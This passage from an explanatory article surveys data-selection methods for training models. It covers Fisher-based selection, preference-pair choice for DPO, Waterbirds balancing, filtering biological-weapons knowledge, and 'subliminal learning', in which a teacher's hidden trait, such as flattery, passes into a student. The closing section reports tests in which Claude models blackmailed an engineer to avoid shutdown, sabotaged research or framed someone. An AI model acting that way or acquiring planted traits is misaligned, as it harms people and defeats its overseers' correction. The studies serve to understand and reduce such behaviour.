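This approach relies on two approximations. It holds the embeddings fixed during selection, but training the whole network then changes them. It also counts every position equally, although in logistic regression an outcome that the model already predicts with near certainty carries little information. Deb and colleagues replace this varying information with a common lower bound, γ > 0. Strictly, no such bound exists, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one direction never carries any information. Excluding that direction makes a positive bound possible, but γ is still close to zero when the model is confident.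 In practice, the criterion selects for variety in the embeddings.

Deb and colleagues first tested it on artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 20 tokens, generated by exactly the logistic model that the method assumes. With 1,000 sentences, FisherSFT matched the lowest maximum error that any other method reached with 2,000. They then broke the approximation by fine-tuning the whole of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on subsets of 10,000 sentences of Shakespeare. GPT-4o compared text from this model with text from one trained on a random subset, using 100 opening phrases, and chose the more fluent:

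| Sentences selected | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FisherSFT preferred over random | 80% | 56% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 74% |

With 100 comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the results for 200 and 1,000 sentences are compatible with no difference. The overall pattern still favours FisherSFT, but sentence length may explain part of it. The budget is a number of sentences, and every extra token raises the criterion, so the method tends to select long sentences and probably trained on more text. That would also explain the large advantage at 5,000 sentences, where each subset contains half the corpus and the two should differ less in variety. A comparison with equal numbers of tokens would separate the effect of length from that of variety.

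### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers also train models on preferences, where a person or another model reads two answers to a request and picks the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly to favour the preferred answers. Optimal design is a popular way to choose the pairs of answers, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several D-optimal versions, including one for DPO.

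Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, target the quality of the final model instead of its coefficients. They prove that, with n labelled pairs, its expected shortfall from the best possible model is, up to constants,

(1/n) tr(FΣ⁻¹)

The matrix Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each combination of parameters, and F measures how strongly that combination affects the model's answers. The criterion has the same form as the sum that ELOS minimises in regression. Because the criterion depends on the best parameters, which are unknown, Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead.

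Their proof assumes that the best model belongs to the class the developer is training. The shortfall then vanishes as n grows. If the assumption fails, a systematic error can remain, and the criterion has no term for it. In simulations that satisfy the assumptions, their design beat uniform random selection, especially with few labels. They also tested it on real language models, where the theory is only approximate:

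- In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. Choosing 175 of 1,000 prompts by the criterion gave a better balance between positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model than taking the first 175. Choosing which two of eight answers to compare for each prompt also helped.
- In the other, they selected half or 60 percent of 160,800 pairs of assistant answers to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Models trained on the selected pairs won more often than models trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs.

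These results are encouraging for a method used outside its assumptions, but "first" and "arbitrary" pairs are weaker comparisons than a stated random draw. If the prompts' order was related to their content, the baseline could have been worse than a random sample.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared selection with random draws in online DPO, where the model generates new answers as training proceeds. Their selection rule picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs of answers whose implied scores differ most. The rule isn't D-optimal, and across several models of up to 7 billion parameters it gave no consistent advantage over random draws and took about 20 times as long per update. They suggest that the model's new answers are already varied and relevant enough for random draws to work well.

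Active selection did help one fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. But neither method corrected the errors of a weak judge. With such a judge, models could win over 90 percent of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of general accuracy. The judge's errors bias the labels, and choosing different pairs for it to label doesn't change its standards.

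*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) chooses fine-tuning examples for the largest expected gain on the target task, subject to a limit on such side effects elsewhere. This limit resembles Montepiedra and Fedorov's limit on bias, but the method predicts both the gain and the side effects from a local approximation around the starting model. It also has to estimate the useful direction of change from only a few target examples.

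### Biased selection on purpose

Methods such as FisherSFT train on the chosen examples without weighting them, so the resulting model need not approach the one that training on the whole pool would produce. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied when this is an advantage. They choose which examples to label using a surrogate model, which they assume predicts the missing labels better than guessing. They found that unbiased selection with inverse-probability weights can be far from the best choice, and that training on a well-chosen subset sometimes beats training on the full pool. For instance, if some examples are very noisy, an ordinary fit may do better without them.

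A small regression illustrates a drawback of the weights. In a pool with an average x of zero, 90 percent of the examples have x = ±0.2 and 10 percent have x = ±1. A developer draws half the training examples from each group and fits a straight line.

| Selection and fit | Variance of the slope (units of σ²/k) |
|---|---|
| Simple random subset | 7.4 |
| Half from each group, weighted | 4.6 |
| Half from each group, unweighted | 1.9 |

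If the relationship is a straight line, the unweighted fit is clearly best. If it instead flattens, so that the true outcome is ±0.2 at x = ±0.2 but only ±0.5 at x = ±1, the best-fitting slope for the whole pool is 0.63. As the number of examples grows, the weighted fit approaches this slope, while the unweighted fit approaches 0.52. With σ = 0.5, the unweighted slope is closer to 0.63 on average until there are about 50 examples, after which the weighted slope is closer.

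### Waterbirds on land

Waterbirds is a standard test of what a network learns from confounded images. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but in 95 percent of the 4,795 training images the background matches the bird:

| | Land background | Water background |
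|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that used only the background would classify 95 percent of these images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' basic comparison, an ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of about 97 percent but only 60 percent in its worst group.

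A random subset keeps the 95 percent match between bird type and background. Selection can remove it because the background of each image is recorded and all four combinations of bird type and background occur. The simplest way is to cut every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5 percent of the data. A random subset of 224 would contain only two or three waterbirds on land.

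Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Networks trained on balanced groups reached about 89 percent accuracy in the worst group, compared with about 86 percent for ordinary training on all the images. Ordinary training had reached only 60 percent in the earlier study, so differences in tuning can matter more than balancing. Yet discarding over 95 percent of the images did not harm accuracy in the worst group, at least for a network that had already learned general visual features from other photographs.

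When nobody has labelled the backgrounds, a developer can look for a proxy for the labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues' *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first network briefly, notes which training images it gets wrong, and repeats those images many times when training a second network. The errors tend to be birds on the unusual background. This raised worst-group accuracy from about 73 to 87 percent, while a method with full group labels reached 91. But *Just Train Twice* still used group labels on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the number of repetitions. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing settings than for training. Without any group labels, a developer can't easily tell which settings have worked.

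In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network trained on the confounded images and retrained only its last layer on a small balanced set, which raised worst-group accuracy to about 93 percent. Despite the network's errors, its earlier layers already contained usable information about the bird, but its last layer had relied too heavily on the background. A small amount of balanced data can correct this, provided such examples exist.

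### Removing knowledge before a model learns it

Filtering, which removes training examples with an unwanted property, is another form of selection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could keep a language model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using filtered data for some of the models. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version, used in the final stage, sent such documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

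The test O'Brien and colleagues used was itself confounded, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's four-option biology questions. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also tested the models without showing the options side by side. In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

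The effect was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood this training more than ten times as long as safeguards added only after a model's main training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid one of the later safeguards.

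But a filter controls only what a model learns in training. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with such passages. The study covered only one kind of knowledge, in fairly small models that had not been trained as assistants.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small set of recognisable documents. They doubt it works as well for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can learn without any particular fact. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on such text. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but research on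 subliminal learning shows one way a tendency can get past a filter.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
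4. Fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than before. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original study also found the effect with code and written reasoning. When each student that had acquired a trait then taught the next, the trait faded only slowly.

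In this experiment the teacher's preference is like a confounder that takes the same value in every row. It affected how the teacher wrote all the examples, so the pool has no overlap, and a filter for mentions of cats finds nothing. If the pool instead mixed examples from different teachers and recorded who wrote each one, the developer could leave that teacher's examples out.

Whether the student picks up the teacher's trait depends heavily on the set-up. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The effect was strongest when that addition was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text around the question. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves in 50 percent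 of its answers when the conversation opened with the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13 percent without it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. They also tested whether the teacher and student must be copies of the same model. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparable student without a biased teacher, and the median increase among those students.

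| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, contrary to what *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued. Sharing them made the effect much stronger in Pythia, the family in the first three rows. In a second family, OLMo, it made no clear difference when teacher and student had trained on different text. The medians leave out students that showed no clear effect, so typical transfer between unrelated models was weaker than the medians suggest.

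Part of the hidden signal is how often the biased teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated sequences with the same number frequencies but no other pattern. Training on these sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Number frequencies are easy to record, so a developer could choose sequences whose frequencies match those of an unbiased model. This might weaken the effect considerably in Pythia but would probably leave most of it in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) prevented transfer by removing the influence of a single direction in the teacher's internal activity from the training data, which changes the examples instead of choosing among them.

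Data selection can also give a student model a trait when no biased teacher wrote the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) starts from 740,000 existing preference pairs. A small model scores each pair using a prompt that describes a trait, such as flattering the user, and the scores determine which 25,000 pairs to keep. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait in several different student models, compared with training on a random 25,000. Each pair may look ordinary, but the selected pairs all lean slightly in the same direction. A developer could use the same scores to balance a subset against flattery, but only if they thought to check for it. Even then, testing for one trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher told to prefer one colour could also make students favour related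 colours.

### Examples like the test, and broader ones

Anthropic found a gap in its training data after testing Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting as an agent with access to a company's email could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

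| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, keeping only responses that behaved well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses written under added ethical instructions | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same approach with more data | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

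The experiment in the second row is the closest to data selection. Kutasov and colleagues generated responses and discarded those in which the model misbehaved, so every remaining example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. Training on these examples removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Filtering with the model that Anthropic normally used to score answers did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to that model's poor judgement of such situations.

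For the third row, they instructed the model to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight while writing its responses, then removed the instructions before training. The responses now gave ethical reasons for the action. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results in the comparisons they repeated, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the improvement from the advice data came from writing better responses, and the subject of the conversations did little by itself. In these conversations a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools to misuse. Kutasov and colleagues also tested the data without the last step of its preparation, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, little better than with no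 extra data.

Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of many other situations, where the model trained on advice had the best overall result. A developer looking only at the original test would have rated the larger set of dilemmas and the advice data about equally. Training on the dilemmas would also have meant that the test could no longer reveal a more general problem.

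Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. None of this material was aimed at the test scenarios, yet the model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from this kind of material persisted through later reinforcement learning. These experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models and Anthropic's own tests, and the researchers warn that the audit can't rule out failures in situations it doesn't include.

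Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mainly to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations without tools, while the dilemmas required the model to act through tools. The rare combination in Waterbirds had 56 images, enough to build a balanced subset, but the safety training had almost no examples that combined a safety problem with available tools, so there was little to select. They created such examples by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing training conversations, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools in these conversations, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster than with the original ones.
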